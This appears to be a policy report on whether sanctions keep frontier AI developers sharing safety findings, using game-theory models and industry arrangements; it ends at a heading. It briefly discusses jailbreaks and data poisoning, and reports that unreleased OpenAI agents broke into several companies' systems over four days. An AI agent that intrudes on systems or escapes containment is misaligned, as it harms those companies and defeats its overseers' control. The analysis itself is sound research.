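# Whether sanctions on defectors sustain cooperation among AI developers sharing safety data

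## What AI developers share about safety, and what counts as defecting

Companies that compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, often called frontier models, also cooperate on safety by exchanging findings about how their models fail, testing one another's systems and reporting accidents. Much of this is voluntary, and a company can gain by taking what its rivals share while keeping its own findings to itself. A company defects when it breaks a sharing arrangement in this or any other way. A sanction is any penalty that someone imposes because of a defection, such as a fine, exclusion, bad publicity, or the withholding of rivals' findings in return.

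Whether sanctions sustain cooperation depends partly on why developers withhold safety data. Some would withhold it regardless of what their rivals did, so sanctions have to make withholding unprofitable for them. Others would share if they could count on their rivals to share too, and for them sanctions matter mainly as assurance that their rivals will.

### The decision to tell a rival

Suppose a researcher at one developer finds a jailbreak (wording that gets past a model's safeguards) that makes the model give instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. Rivals train their models similarly, so the jailbreak probably works on those too. The developer can fix its own model and say nothing, or it can send the details to its competitors' security teams.

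If rivals fix the same flaw, a person with bad intentions cannot exploit it by switching to another chatbot. A disaster involving one company's model would probably bring public anger and hurried legislation against the whole industry, including the company that had fixed its own product. A developer that shares may also learn about the next flaw from a competitor before attackers find it.

Everyone benefits when a developer shares a safety flaw it has found, but most of the drawbacks fall on that developer. Its rivals get weeks of its researchers' work for free, and it gives up the advantage of selling the safer product. A written account of the flaw shows that the company knew about it, and a regulator or plaintiff could later ask for that account. The press may also learn of the flaw and which company found it. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves, so the company's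 lawyers will want to review any sharing arrangement.

Developers have already shared safety findings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to its March 2025 announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum's staff helped notify researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. Both companies were publishing this material anyway, so they gave up less by telling rivals than a developer would by revealing a flaw it could have kept quiet.

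### Information sharing, incident reporting and joint evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety findings among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Participants share findings before any particular accident, and each both gives and receives. The jailbreak case is an example. Because the exchange is reciprocal, it depends on trust, and the Forum argues that it quickly loses value once contributors fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or the loss of a competitive edge.

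Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets a set definition. Information flows only from company to authority, usually because a law requires it. How much companies must report depends on the threshold lawmakers set. The Forum would leave near misses and other minor warning signs to voluntary sharing, because it argues that broad duties make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes that developers report near misses to government, outside experts and one another. The Forum also distinguishes reporting from incident response, which means containing an incident and recovering from it.

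In joint evaluation, developers test one another's models or run agreed tests and exchange the results. The Forum's definitions do not include it. The main example is OpenAI and Anthropic, which tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the weaknesses they found (SBS News, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, September 2026, in Korean). During 2026 their lawyers worked on a legally binding version. Under the terms reported in Rai (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, each company would access the other's commercially available models through an API, the interface that paying software customers use, and neither would keep the other's data. It is unclear whether they concluded the deal, and both declined to comment to the press.

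A tester who looks for flaws directly has less need to trust the other side's disclosures. Under the reported terms, though, the tester would see only models already on sale and would miss a dangerous capability in an unreleased one.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

All member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement on information sharing in March 2025. The Forum lists six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI or any Chinese developer. The signatories share three categories of information.

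- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** are defects that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended working, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data).
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can exchange information about likely attackers, their methods and the traces they leave.
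- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, among them help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and a model's capacity to act on its own.

Recipients may use what they learn for nine purposes: detecting threats, developing models safely, planning their response to incidents, evaluating models, strengthening safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety guidance, monitoring for misuse, and looking for weaknesses in their own systems. The Forum explicitly restricts most of these to safety and security. Safe development includes generating synthetic data to fine-tune a model (train it further) where it has known safety gaps. The restriction can be hard to apply there because training on such data may make a company's product better as well as safer.

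In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported on the first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It says that members shared information of all three sorts, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this supported their efforts to make their models more secure. The Forum also drew on the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and computer security. In its May brief, it goes a little further and claims concrete improvements across member firms. Neither document gives the number of findings exchanged, who contributed them or which flaws companies fixed after a rival's warning. Both accounts could therefore fit six companies that share nearly everything, or one that shares a lot and five that share little.

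The Forum has published very little on enforcement. Its announcement, progress update and brief set out no penalty for breach, no complaints procedure and no check on whether a member has disclosed what it knows. The contract may contain some remedy, since the members' lawyers helped draft its legal protections. But a remedy that outsiders have never seen gives a prospective member little reason for confidence.

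The Frontier Model Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In late June its summary page, *FMF Information Sharing*, still listed the May brief as the latest news. Meanwhile, members had found another use for the Forum's channel. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* describes how the three companies exchange signs of adversarial distillation, in which an outsider breaches their terms of service by training a cheaper model on their models' answers. All three lose money to the same copiers, so each has a commercial reason to contribute. Their cooperation here is poor evidence that they would also tell one another about their own embarrassing faults.

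AI developers worked on separate arrangements from September to early December 2026. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported a plan for a new standards body without government oversight. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it is not legally binding, imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. The signatories promise to meet regularly to develop standards. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Such auditors examine whether a company's own controls work, not whether the company told its rivals what it had found.

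### Forms of defection and how visible they are

A member can break a sharing arrangement in several ways, and rivals' chances of noticing differ a great deal.

| Form of defection | Example | What rivals can see |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | A developer repairs a jailbreak and tells nobody | Almost nothing, until someone else finds the flaw or an employee talks |
| Delaying | It tells rivals only after launching its own repaired model | The date of the disclosure, but rarely the date of the discovery |
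| Distorting | It understates what a model can do, or leaves out the step that makes an attack work | A good deal if they can repeat the test; little if the model is unreleased |
| Misusing | It uses a rival's findings to improve its product or to attack the rival in advertising | Public attacks at once; use in training hardly ever |
| Leaving after benefiting | It collects the others' findings and then quits | The departure itself, immediately |

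Withholding safety data causes the most trouble, because a company that hides a flaw looks the same as one that never found any. Leaving the group is the easiest defection to see, so a self-interested member has a reason to stay, attend the meetings and share only trivial information.

Delay in sharing details is hard to judge even when everyone knows about it. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by AI companies threatened current encryption, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others urged organisations to change to newer methods. The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that his firm had been briefed but could not yet give all the details. This flaw was in systems everybody uses rather than in a rival's model, but the same problem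 arises with jailbreaks. A finder who withholds details may be protecting the public from attackers or its own lead from rivals, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Anyone who punishes delay will therefore sometimes impose a false sanction, a penalty on a party that kept the rules.

### Available sanctions and who could impose them

Other developers can impose peer sanctions on a defector. The simplest is to withhold safety data in return, which any company can do on its own. This is a crude sanction because it leaves the defector's models vulnerable, so its users and the wider public bear part of the penalty. Developers could also refuse joint tests, cut off the defector's access to their models, expose the defection publicly, or sue if a contract gives them grounds.

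Exclusion from the group needs a collective decision. The technology news site DIGIT reported that when the Forum began, its founders said existing members would decide who could join, based on a strong commitment to safety and a willingness to take part in joint work. The power to admit members does not by itself establish a power to expel them. Kolt and colleagues would build exclusion into the ordinary rules through a principle of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. This rewards joining and stops outsiders from free-riding. It works well against a company that contributes nothing, but one that shares minor findings and withholds serious ones would still qualify unless somebody checks the quality of contributions.

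A developer that sanctions another always loses something itself, whether legal fees, a good relationship or the other developer's future warnings. Each developer would rather leave the punishing to others, which economists call second-order free riding, and if they all wait, defectors go unpunished.

Third-party sanctions come from a regulator, a court or a joint body. A regulator can fine a company that breaks a legal duty to report, and a court can award damages for breach of contract. A joint body could suspend members or withdraw its approval. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that might become such a joint body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it is modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, and would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents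 and certifying auditors. The founders have not yet decided what it could do to a company that ignores those standards.

### Deterrence and reassurance

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models for the position of the developer with the jailbreak.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other side does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Developers face this situation if they gain more from the head start a withheld finding gives them than they lose by withholding it. They then stay silent whether or not they expect their rivals to share.

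In an assurance game, each side does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and defecting if the other defects. A developer in this position values the exchange more than the head start it would get by withholding its findings, but does not want to be the only one sharing. Two such developers can share with each other for years, or both can withhold their findings for years because neither has a reason to trust the other.

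A conditional cooperator is a party that cooperates if it expects enough others to do so. While it lacks that expectation, it is a reluctant cooperator, and outsiders cannot distinguish its silence from a committed defector's.

A sanction can encourage sharing in two ways. It directly deters developers from withholding safety data by making withholding less profitable. It also indirectly reassures them that their rivals will share. Suppose a developer is willing to disclose its jailbreaks if its rivals do the same, and a credible fine for withholding comes into force. Although the developer might never pay the fine, it begins to share because it now expects its rivals, who face the same fine, to share as well.

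A penalty deters a developer if that developer believes it will be imposed. It reassures the other developers only if they know about it and believe it works on its target, so a confidential clause or a quiet reprimand can do little to reassure them. The signs of success also differ between deterrence and reassurance. A sanction that reassures may never need to be imposed, so a record without fines could mean either that it works or that nobody enforces it. How large and how likely the penalty must be depends on what each side stands to gain.

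Developers may have different incentives to share safety data. A company with a long technical lead may have little to learn from the others and much to lose by sharing, while two companies further back would both gain from an exchange. A single rule would then have to deter the leader from withholding data and reassure each of the other two that its counterpart will share.

### Punishing an incident and punishing silence about it

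In this report, a developer defects if it hides an accident its model caused from those it had agreed to tell. Causing the accident does not itself count as defecting. Penalties for accidents can work against penalties for hiding them, because they give developers a reason to stay silent.

SBS News reports that in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) spent four days breaking into the systems of OpenAI and other companies, including Hugging Face. A fine for an intrusion like this gives every developer a reason to contain its agents better, but it also gives a developer whose agents escape unnoticed a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the escape would bring the fine. A fine for failing to report discourages silence, but only to the extent that someone can discover what the company hid. Other companies can report a break-in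 to their own systems, but if the agents had damaged only OpenAI's machines, outsiders would have depended on OpenAI to tell them.

Lawmakers can set a lighter penalty for an accident that a company reports promptly than for one it conceals. If the penalty is too light, however, a careless developer could escape the consequences of an accident by reporting it. Kolt and colleagues expect reporting itself to encourage some caution, because outside scrutiny would discourage developers from rushing ahead at the expense of safety. That scrutiny also gives a company with something to hide a reason not to report.

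Rivals can punish candour without any formal sanction. If a developer discloses a flaw and competitors use the disclosure to win over its customers, the next developer to find a flaw has a reason to keep quiet. The Frontier Model Forum argues that legal duties could also discourage disclosure, because companies will limit what they say in a sharing forum if taking part requires them to report to a regulator. The Forum has an interest in this argument, since it represents the companies that would bear those duties. The argument is still plausible, and it is strongest for findings that nobody outside the company could have discovered.

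## How a sanction can deter a defector or reassure a reluctant cooperator

Game theorists use numbers called payoffs to represent how much each outcome is worth to a player. The payoffs in the following example are illustrative, and different ones would change its thresholds.

Two developers each decide whether to share or withhold the flaws they find, without knowing the other's decision. Each gets 3 if both share and 2 if both withhold. If only one shares, the sharer gets 0 and the withholder gets 3.5, because it learns from its rival and keeps its own head start. Without sanctions, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer does better by withholding whether it expects its rival to share (3.5 rather than 3) or to withhold (2 rather than 0). Both therefore withhold and get 2, although they would each get 3 if both shared.

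### How large a fine must be

Let x be the expected sanction for withholding, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. A fine of 10 with a one-in-ten chance of detection gives x = 1. If both developers face this sanction, each has the following payoffs.

| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer shares | 3 | 0 |
| Developer withholds | 3.5 − x | 2 − x |

If the rival shares, sharing is better when 3 > 3.5 − x, or x > 0.5. If the rival withholds, sharing is better when 0 > 2 − x, or x > 2. A sanction below 0.5 does not change the developer's choice, because withholding is still dominant, meaning that it gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does. Above 2, sharing is dominant, so a developer shares even if it expects its rival to withhold.

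When the sanction x is between 0.5 and 2, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, and the developer's decision depends on the probability p it assigns to its rival sharing. Sharing has an expected payoff of 3p, and withholding has an expected payoff of 3.5p + 2(1 − p) − x = 2 + 1.5p − x. Sharing is therefore at least as good when p is at least (2 − x)/1.5. At x = 1, the developer shares only if it thinks the probability that its rival will share is at least two-thirds.

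A sanction in this middle range can do harm. If x = 1 and each developer still expects the other to withhold, both withhold, and each gets 1 after the expected penalty, compared with 2 under no sanction. Raising x above 2 removes that danger but is difficult when withholding is rarely detected. With a one-in-twenty chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed 40, more than thirteen times what a developer gets from a full exchange.

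### Winning over a reluctant cooperator

Another developer gets only 2.5 from withholding while its rival shares, perhaps because it cares more about preventing accidents across the industry or has less use for a head start. It gets 3 when both share, so it wants to share with a rival that shares, and only fear of being the lone sharer holds it back. By the same calculation as before, it shares when p is at least (2 − x)/2.5. The table compares how confident each developer must be that its rival will share.

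| Expected sanction on the developer | Confidence needed if lone withholding pays 3.5 | Confidence needed if lone withholding pays 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never shares | 80% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 60% |
| 1 | 67% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose this reluctant cooperator thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will share. With no sanction, it needs that chance to be 80% before it will share, so it withholds. An expected sanction of 1 on its own withholding lowers the requirement to 40%, so it shares. This is deterrence, because the sanction changed the developer's behaviour by making its own withholding less profitable.

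A sanction on the rival alone can have the same result. If the rival faces an expected sanction above 2, sharing is its best choice whatever anyone else does. A reluctant cooperator that knows this becomes almost certain that its rival will share, so it shares too. The sanction works on the reluctant cooperator purely by reassurance, since its own payoffs are unchanged. The reluctant cooperator does not need complete faith in the enforcer. If it believes there is a 60% chance that the sanction is real, and otherwise keeps its old estimate of 50%, its overall confidence that the rival will share is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, which is just enough for it to share.

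A weaker sanction on the rival reassures the reluctant cooperator less reliably. At x = 1, a rival that would gain 3.5 from being the only one to withhold shares only if it is at least 67% confident that the reluctant cooperator will share. The reluctant cooperator then has to guess what its rival expects of it, and both may withhold even though both would rather share.

Shinada and Yamagishi (2007), in *Punishing Free-riders*, call deterrence the direct effect of punishment and reassurance the indirect effect. They contrast their view with that of the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that rational, self-interested people would serve a common interest only if each had a separate, individual incentive to do so. Olson's argument allows only for deterrence, whereas Shinada and Yamagishi tested both effects separately in the laboratory.

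### Fining only the developer that took advantage

A sharing arrangement might penalise only members that take others' findings and give nothing back. Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoners' Dilemma*, modelled a penalty of this kind in a large population whose members meet in random pairs. Some always defect. The others play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying their partner's last move. In Kangas's numerical example, cooperators do better than defectors once a third of the population cooperates. A penalty that halves the gain from exploiting a cooperator lowers this threshold to a fifth, and one that removes the gain lowers it to a seventh.

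Kangas treats the remaining seventh as defectors whom no such penalty can eliminate, but in the model the threshold is a tipping point. A population above it moves towards universal cooperation, and one below it moves towards universal defection. The penalty makes cooperation easier to start but doesn't guarantee it. Only a large enough penalty on every defector, whoever their partner is, removes the tipping point.

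The sharing game gives the same result. If a fine with an expected cost of y falls only on a lone withholder, a developer with 3.5 to gain must be at least 2/(1.5 + y) confident that its rival will share. That threshold is 57% when y is 2 and still 17% when y is 10. The fine doesn't motivate a developer that expects its rival to withhold, because neither is fined if both withhold. A rule that excludes members who take data without sharing any could therefore protect a working exchange, but it would give nobody a reason to share first in a forum where everyone withholds.

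### Hobbes and Levi on going first

Hobbes (1651) described the problem of going first in *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan*. When two sides each promise to do something later and no ruler can enforce the agreement, whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will perform after" and risks handing an advantage to an enemy. Hobbes concluded that any reasonable suspicion makes such an agreement void. If a common power can compel both sides, the suspicion is no longer reasonable, and the side due to go first must do so.

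Hobbes thought that promises alone are too weak to restrain ambition and greed, so his ruler deters people from breaking them by threatening punishment. The ruler's power over one party also makes it safe for the other to keep its promise. A developer reluctant to share safety data can reason the same way if its rival faces a fine for withholding. Hobbes added that a promise to accuse oneself is invalid without an assurance of pardon. A duty to report one's own accidents raises the same difficulty if the report brings a penalty.

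The political scientist Margaret Levi made a similar argument about taxpayers in 1988, which Ostrom (1990) quotes and builds on in *Governing the Commons*. Levi described tax payment as quasi-voluntary compliance. Most people pay without being forced as long as they believe that the government will keep its side of the bargain and that other taxpayers are paying too, but the state can coerce those it catches evading. Levi argued that this conditional cooperation depends on coercion, because enforcement gives people confidence that they are not the only ones paying. Earlier theorists had treated it as an alternative to coercion.

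In Levi's account, taxpayers must also think that their money achieves something, a condition that the sharing game leaves out. A developer might likewise stop contributing if it saw no rival use its disclosures to fix a flaw, even if it were sure that everyone else contributed.

### Withholding in return

Now suppose that nobody can impose a fine, and a developer's only sanction is to stop sharing with a rival that has withheld. This sanction can work only if the developers deal with each other repeatedly. So suppose they repeat the original game, in which a developer gets 3.5 if it withholds while the other shares. Each developer shares until it discovers that the other has withheld, then withholds permanently.

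The result depends on how much each developer cares about the future. The discount factor d is the value a developer places today on a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is close to 1 for a patient developer that expects the exchange to last, and lower for one that expects to win a race soon or doubts that the exchange will survive. Let k be the number of rounds before the rival discovers that a developer is withholding data.

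A developer that always shares averages 3 per round. One that withholds gets 3.5 in each of the first k rounds and 2 in every round after that. With discounting, the first k rounds together have a weight of 1 − d^k and all later rounds together have a weight of d^k. The withholder therefore averages 3.5(1 − d^k) + 2d^k, or 3.5 − 1.5d^k. Sharing is at least as good when d^k is at least 1/3.

If discovery takes one round, even a rather impatient developer, with a discount factor of 0.33, will share. The minimum discount factor rises to 0.76 if discovery takes four rounds and to 0.91 if it takes twelve. The developers cannot make up for slow detection by extending the punishment, because permanent withholding is already the longest one available.

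Repeated dealing also reassures a reluctant cooperator, because it can stop sharing once it discovers that its rival is withholding. Suppose the reluctant cooperator in the earlier example has a discount factor of 0.9, and each developer either shares until it discovers that the other is withholding or never shares. To share in a single round, the reluctant cooperator needed to be 80% confident that its rival would share too. With repeated rounds, it needs to be only 17% confident if it can discover a withholding rival after one round, but 45% confident if discovery takes four rounds.

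The threat of permanent withholding is not fully credible, because after a defection both developers get 2 per round when they could get 3 by sharing again. A developer that expects to be forgiven quickly has less to fear from being caught.

### False sanctions and the choice to stay out

The calculations so far assume that only withholders are sanctioned. If an enforcer sometimes penalises a developer that did share, the incentive to share depends on the difference between the expected sanctions for withholding and for sharing. A very large fine can keep that difference wide even when mistakes are common, but an honest developer may then prefer not to join. In the sharing game, two honest members each gain 1 compared with having no exchange, so neither will join if it expects to lose more than 1 to false sanctions.

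A model posted on an online forum in August 2026 combines these limits into a "fine window". Its author has no formal training in computer science or game theory and presents the inputs as illustrative, but the algebra is simple to check. To stop cheating, the fine must be larger than

To deter a developer from cheating, the sanction must be larger than (gain from cheating + cost of following the rules − cost of hiding the violation) ÷ (chance of punishing a cheater − chance of punishing an honest member).

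To keep honest developers in, it must be smaller than

(value of membership − cost of following the rules) ÷ (chance of punishing an honest member).

In the author's example, the gain from cheating is 0.35, the cost of following the rules is 0.20, the cost of hiding is 0.10 and the value of membership is 0.48, all in the same unit, which could be billions of euros. Cheaters have a 50% chance of being fined and honest members a 6% chance. The fine must then be above about 1.02 to deter cheating and below about 4.67 to keep membership worthwhile for honest members.

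The wide range of workable fines depends on accurate detection. If the chance of catching a cheater fell to 25% and the chance of punishing an honest member rose to 12%, the fine would have to be above 3.46 to stop cheating and below 2.33 to keep honest developers in, so no fine would do both. Detection could realistically be this poor for safety data, because withholding is hard to see. In that case, catching more cheaters and punishing fewer honest members would help, but raising the fine would not.

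In this model, membership becomes more valuable as the arrangement covers more of the industry. At a fine of 1.46, an honest developer joins only if members hold more than 36% of the relevant AI capacity. Joining is therefore its own assurance problem, since each developer may wait for others to join first.

### Punishing on uncertain evidence

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies companies that punish one another without seeing who has cheated. The companies form a cartel and agree to restrict output so prices stay high. Each sees the market price but not the others' output. The price may be low because a member is secretly overproducing or because customers are buying less.

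The cartel in the model chooses a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, all members spend a fixed period producing as much as they would without an agreement, then restrict output again. Nobody cheats in the resulting equilibrium, so every member can work out that the low price came from weak demand. They all carry out the punishment anyway, because otherwise overproducing would become profitable and the agreement would no longer restrain them. In an example close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, a ten-week price war breaks out about once a year.

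Developers that share safety data face similar uncertainty, because each can see how many flaws a rival reports but not how many it has found. Suppose the two developers in the original game suspend sharing for a fixed number of rounds whenever reports fall below an agreed number. Reports fall that low in 5% of rounds when both share and in 30% when one withholds, and the discount factor is 0.9. Withholding once gains a developer 0.5 but raises the chance of a suspension by 25 percentage points. A two-round suspension would lower its payoff by about 1.6 in present value, so the expected loss from withholding is 0.4, which is too small to deter it. A three-round suspension would lower its payoff by about 2.2, which raises the expected loss to 0.54, just enough to deter it. Even if neither developer ever hid a flaw, they would repeatedly share for an average of twenty rounds and then suspend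 sharing for three.

Green and Porter showed that price wars can hold a cartel together, though economists had often read them as signs that it was collapsing. An interruption in safety sharing would likewise not prove that the arrangement had failed. Unlike a price war, which benefits customers, a suspension of safety sharing puts the public at risk. Green and Porter also assumed that a cartel cannot single out a suspected cheat. Developers could cut off one member and continue sharing with the rest, but only if their evidence pointed to that member.

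### Who bears the cost of punishing

With only two developers, one that withholds in return at first raises its own payoff from 0 to 2. In a larger group, punishing often benefits everyone else but leaves the punisher worse off. Suppose one of six members is withholding, and any other member could expose it but would lose 0.6 by doing so. Exposure would make the defector share again, which is worth 0.2 to each of the other five. Together they would gain 1, but a member acting alone would lose 0.6 to gain 0.2. This is second-order free riding, and if every member can foresee it, the threat of exposure is not credible.

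Some theorists answer that the burden of punishing shrinks at each further level, so punishing members who failed to punish is less of a burden than punishing the original defector. Shinada and Yamagishi add that each punishment achieves more when it also reassures reluctant cooperators. If the same exposure persuaded three of them to start sharing, and the findings of each were worth 0.2 to the accuser, the accuser would gain 0.8 in total, enough to make up for what it lost by exposing the defector. This reassurance works only where there are many reluctant cooperators and they learn about the punishment.

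Ostrom examined communities that had solved the problem, including villages that managed mountain land in Switzerland and Japan and farmers who shared irrigation water in Spain and the Philippines. No outside authority enforced their rules day to day. The users watched one another or hired guards who answered to them, and compliance was high. In one Philippine federation of irrigation groups, members owed an average of 39 days of unpaid work a year and missed only about two.

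Part of Ostrom's explanation is that these communities made watching easy or rewarding. Where farmers took water in turns, the next farmer waited at the gate and would notice at once if the one before him took too long. Some Spanish guards kept a portion of the fines. Users also learned by watching whether others were complying. They needed to know this to cooperate safely, because each had in effect promised to follow the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as most others did.

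Joint evaluation could give AI developers a similar private reason to monitor. A company that tests a rival's model learns about attacks that may also work on its own model, and can compare its findings with what the rival disclosed. The comparison with Ostrom's farmers is less encouraging in other respects. They expected their grandchildren to work the same land, which corresponds to a discount factor near 1, and they did not differ greatly in wealth or skill. Ostrom also chose these communities because they had lasted while others failed, and she described the principles she drew from them as still quite speculative.

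### Starting with small penalties

Ostrom found no community that responded to a single defection with permanent withholding, although that rule is convenient in theory. The communities she studied used graduated sanctions, which begin with a small fine and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence, in some cases as far as banishment. Even a small penalty can reassure the offender, who learns from being caught that others who break the rules will probably be caught too. Ostrom warned that a heavy fine on someone who broke a rule because of an unusual hardship may cause resentment and make that person less willing to comply in future.

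In the sharing game, a reluctant cooperator that withheld once out of distrust may need only evidence that others are monitored to share again. A developer that stands to gain 3.5 by withholding needs a larger expected sanction. A small first fine will not deter it unless it expects later fines and takes them seriously.

How much rule-breaking a community can tolerate depends on the damage a single breach can do. During the 1930s depression, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka broke the rules of the common forest, and inspectors kept quiet out of sympathy. The villagers limited what they took, and the forest survived. In another village, Shiwa, a severe drought tempted farmers to cut the dikes and steal water, and one cut could have ruined many of them. All the adult men patrolled every night until the drought ended. Developers could let a late report of a minor jailbreak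 pass with a reminder, but a concealed flaw that helps someone make a pathogen could do great harm the first time, when a system of escalating penalties would still impose only its mildest one.

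## What formal models of AI development races say about sanctions

The sharing game starts from assumed payoffs. Several researchers have instead modelled the race between AI developers that might produce such payoffs. In their models, a developer cooperates by working carefully or slowly and defects by cutting corners or speeding up. The results apply to sharing safety data only to the extent that withholding a finding resembles skipping a safety test.

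### Five factors that favour cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) considers two companies that each decide whether to invest enough in safety. The paper, written while all three worked at OpenAI, identifies five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate. The table matches these factors to the sharing game.

| Factor | Meaning in the sharing game | Effect of an expected sanction x for withholding |
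|---|---|---|
| High trust | The developer thinks its rival will probably share | Trust rises if the rival faces the sanction too |
| Shared upside | Each gets 3 if both share | None |
| Low exposure | A lone sharer gets 0, so exposure is high | None |
| Low advantage | A lone withholder gets 3.5 | The 3.5 falls to 3.5 − x |
| Shared downside | Each gets 2 if both withhold | The 2 falls to 2 − x |

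A sanction for withholding therefore directly lowers the payoff from withholding, both when the other developer shares ("low advantage") and when it also withholds ("shared downside"). Askell and colleagues put regulators' fines under the same two headings. The sanction doesn't reduce exposure, the loss a developer risks by sharing alone, unless the enforcer passes the fine on to the developer that shared. Otherwise, that developer still gets 0, however much its rival pays.

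Trust depends partly on the other four factors. If a company has more to gain from cooperating, its rival has more reason to expect cooperation and becomes more willing to cooperate itself. This is the reassurance effect, although Askell and colleagues do not work out how much trust a given penalty creates. Trust can also decline, since a company that visibly loses confidence in its rival gives the rival a reason to cooperate less. Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness because a mistake or a misreading could otherwise start this decline. They also warn that a vague agreement may leave companies with no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, and so no definite violation to respond to.

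### A race between safe and unsafe teams

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two teams racing to complete W steps of development. In each round, a team either plays safe, paying a cost c to advance one step, or plays unsafe, advancing s > 1 steps at no cost. The teams divide a market income b each round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. A team that always plays unsafe has a probability q of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. The probability is proportionally lower for a team that plays unsafe in only some rounds.

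In their main example, W is 100, s is 1.5, B is 10,000, b is 4 and c is 1. A safe team needs 100 rounds to finish and an unsafe one about 67. The prize is so much larger than the market income that payoffs depend almost entirely on who wins it, and Han and colleagues treat this as a short race. They use evolutionary game theory rather than assuming that teams are perfectly rational. In their model, a population of 100 teams meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

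Each team's payoff in the model is averaged per round, so a prize that comes sooner counts for more. Measured in units of B/W and ignoring market income, two safe teams average 1/2 each. Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast but lose everything with probability q, so they average s(1 − q)/2 each. The pair therefore does better playing safe when q is greater than 1 − 1/s.

Safe play spreads under a different condition. An unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize and earns s(1 − q) on average, while the safe team gets nothing. In a population split equally between the two, safe play earns more only if 1/2 + 0 > s(1 − q) + s(1 − q)/2, which means q must exceed 1 − 1/(3s).

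Between the two bounds, private and collective interests conflict. The teams would all do better if they all played safe, but unsafe play takes over. When s is 1.5, this happens at disaster risks between 0.33 and 0.78. Above that range, the risk is high enough that safe play spreads without help. Below it, unsafe play spreads and leaves the teams better off as a group.

That last result depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the teams' average payoff, which leaves out users and bystanders. If a disaster also harmed the public nine times as much as it harmed the teams, counting that harm would lower the bottom of the conflict region from 0.33 to about 0.03, and hardly any reckless development would still look beneficial.

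The region also widens as more teams join, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. Its upper end rises from 0.78 to 0.94 with five teams, and the same formula puts it at 0.95 for the six member firms of the Frontier Model Forum.

### Why tit-for-tat does not help in a short race

Han and colleagues added a team that plays tit-for-tat, starting with safe play. This strategy protects cooperation in many repeated games, but in the short race it did not move either boundary of the conflict region.

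When a tit-for-tat team meets an unsafe one, the unsafe team is half a step ahead after the first round. The tit-for-tat team then becomes unsafe too, so both move at the same speed, and the team that was unsafe from the start keeps its lead to the end and takes the whole prize. Retaliation only reduces that team's market income to 2 a round, from the 2.4 it would have received against a team that stayed safe, while the prize is worth 150 a round to it if it avoids disaster.

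A sanction that takes away market income fails for the same reason. In one version of the model, an unsafe team may be caught in any round and lose that round's income. Han and colleagues found that this made little difference in a short race, even when a team that was caught also lost its income in later rounds. A fine has to be large compared with the prize, and one set as a share of current sales may be far too small if a developer expects to dominate the market.

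Tit-for-tat does better in a race of a million steps, where the prize is distant and each round's income matters more. It withstands competition from unsafe teams at lower levels of disaster risk than unconditional safe play does when detection is weak, but unconditional safe play does better when detection is strong.

Withholding safety data from a developer that has withheld its own is therefore a weak sanction in a short race and a stronger one in a long race. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race in which companies compete to stay ahead. A regular exchange of jailbreaks fits that description fairly well, but a developer that expects a decisive lead within a year is in a short race.

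### Slowing an offender down

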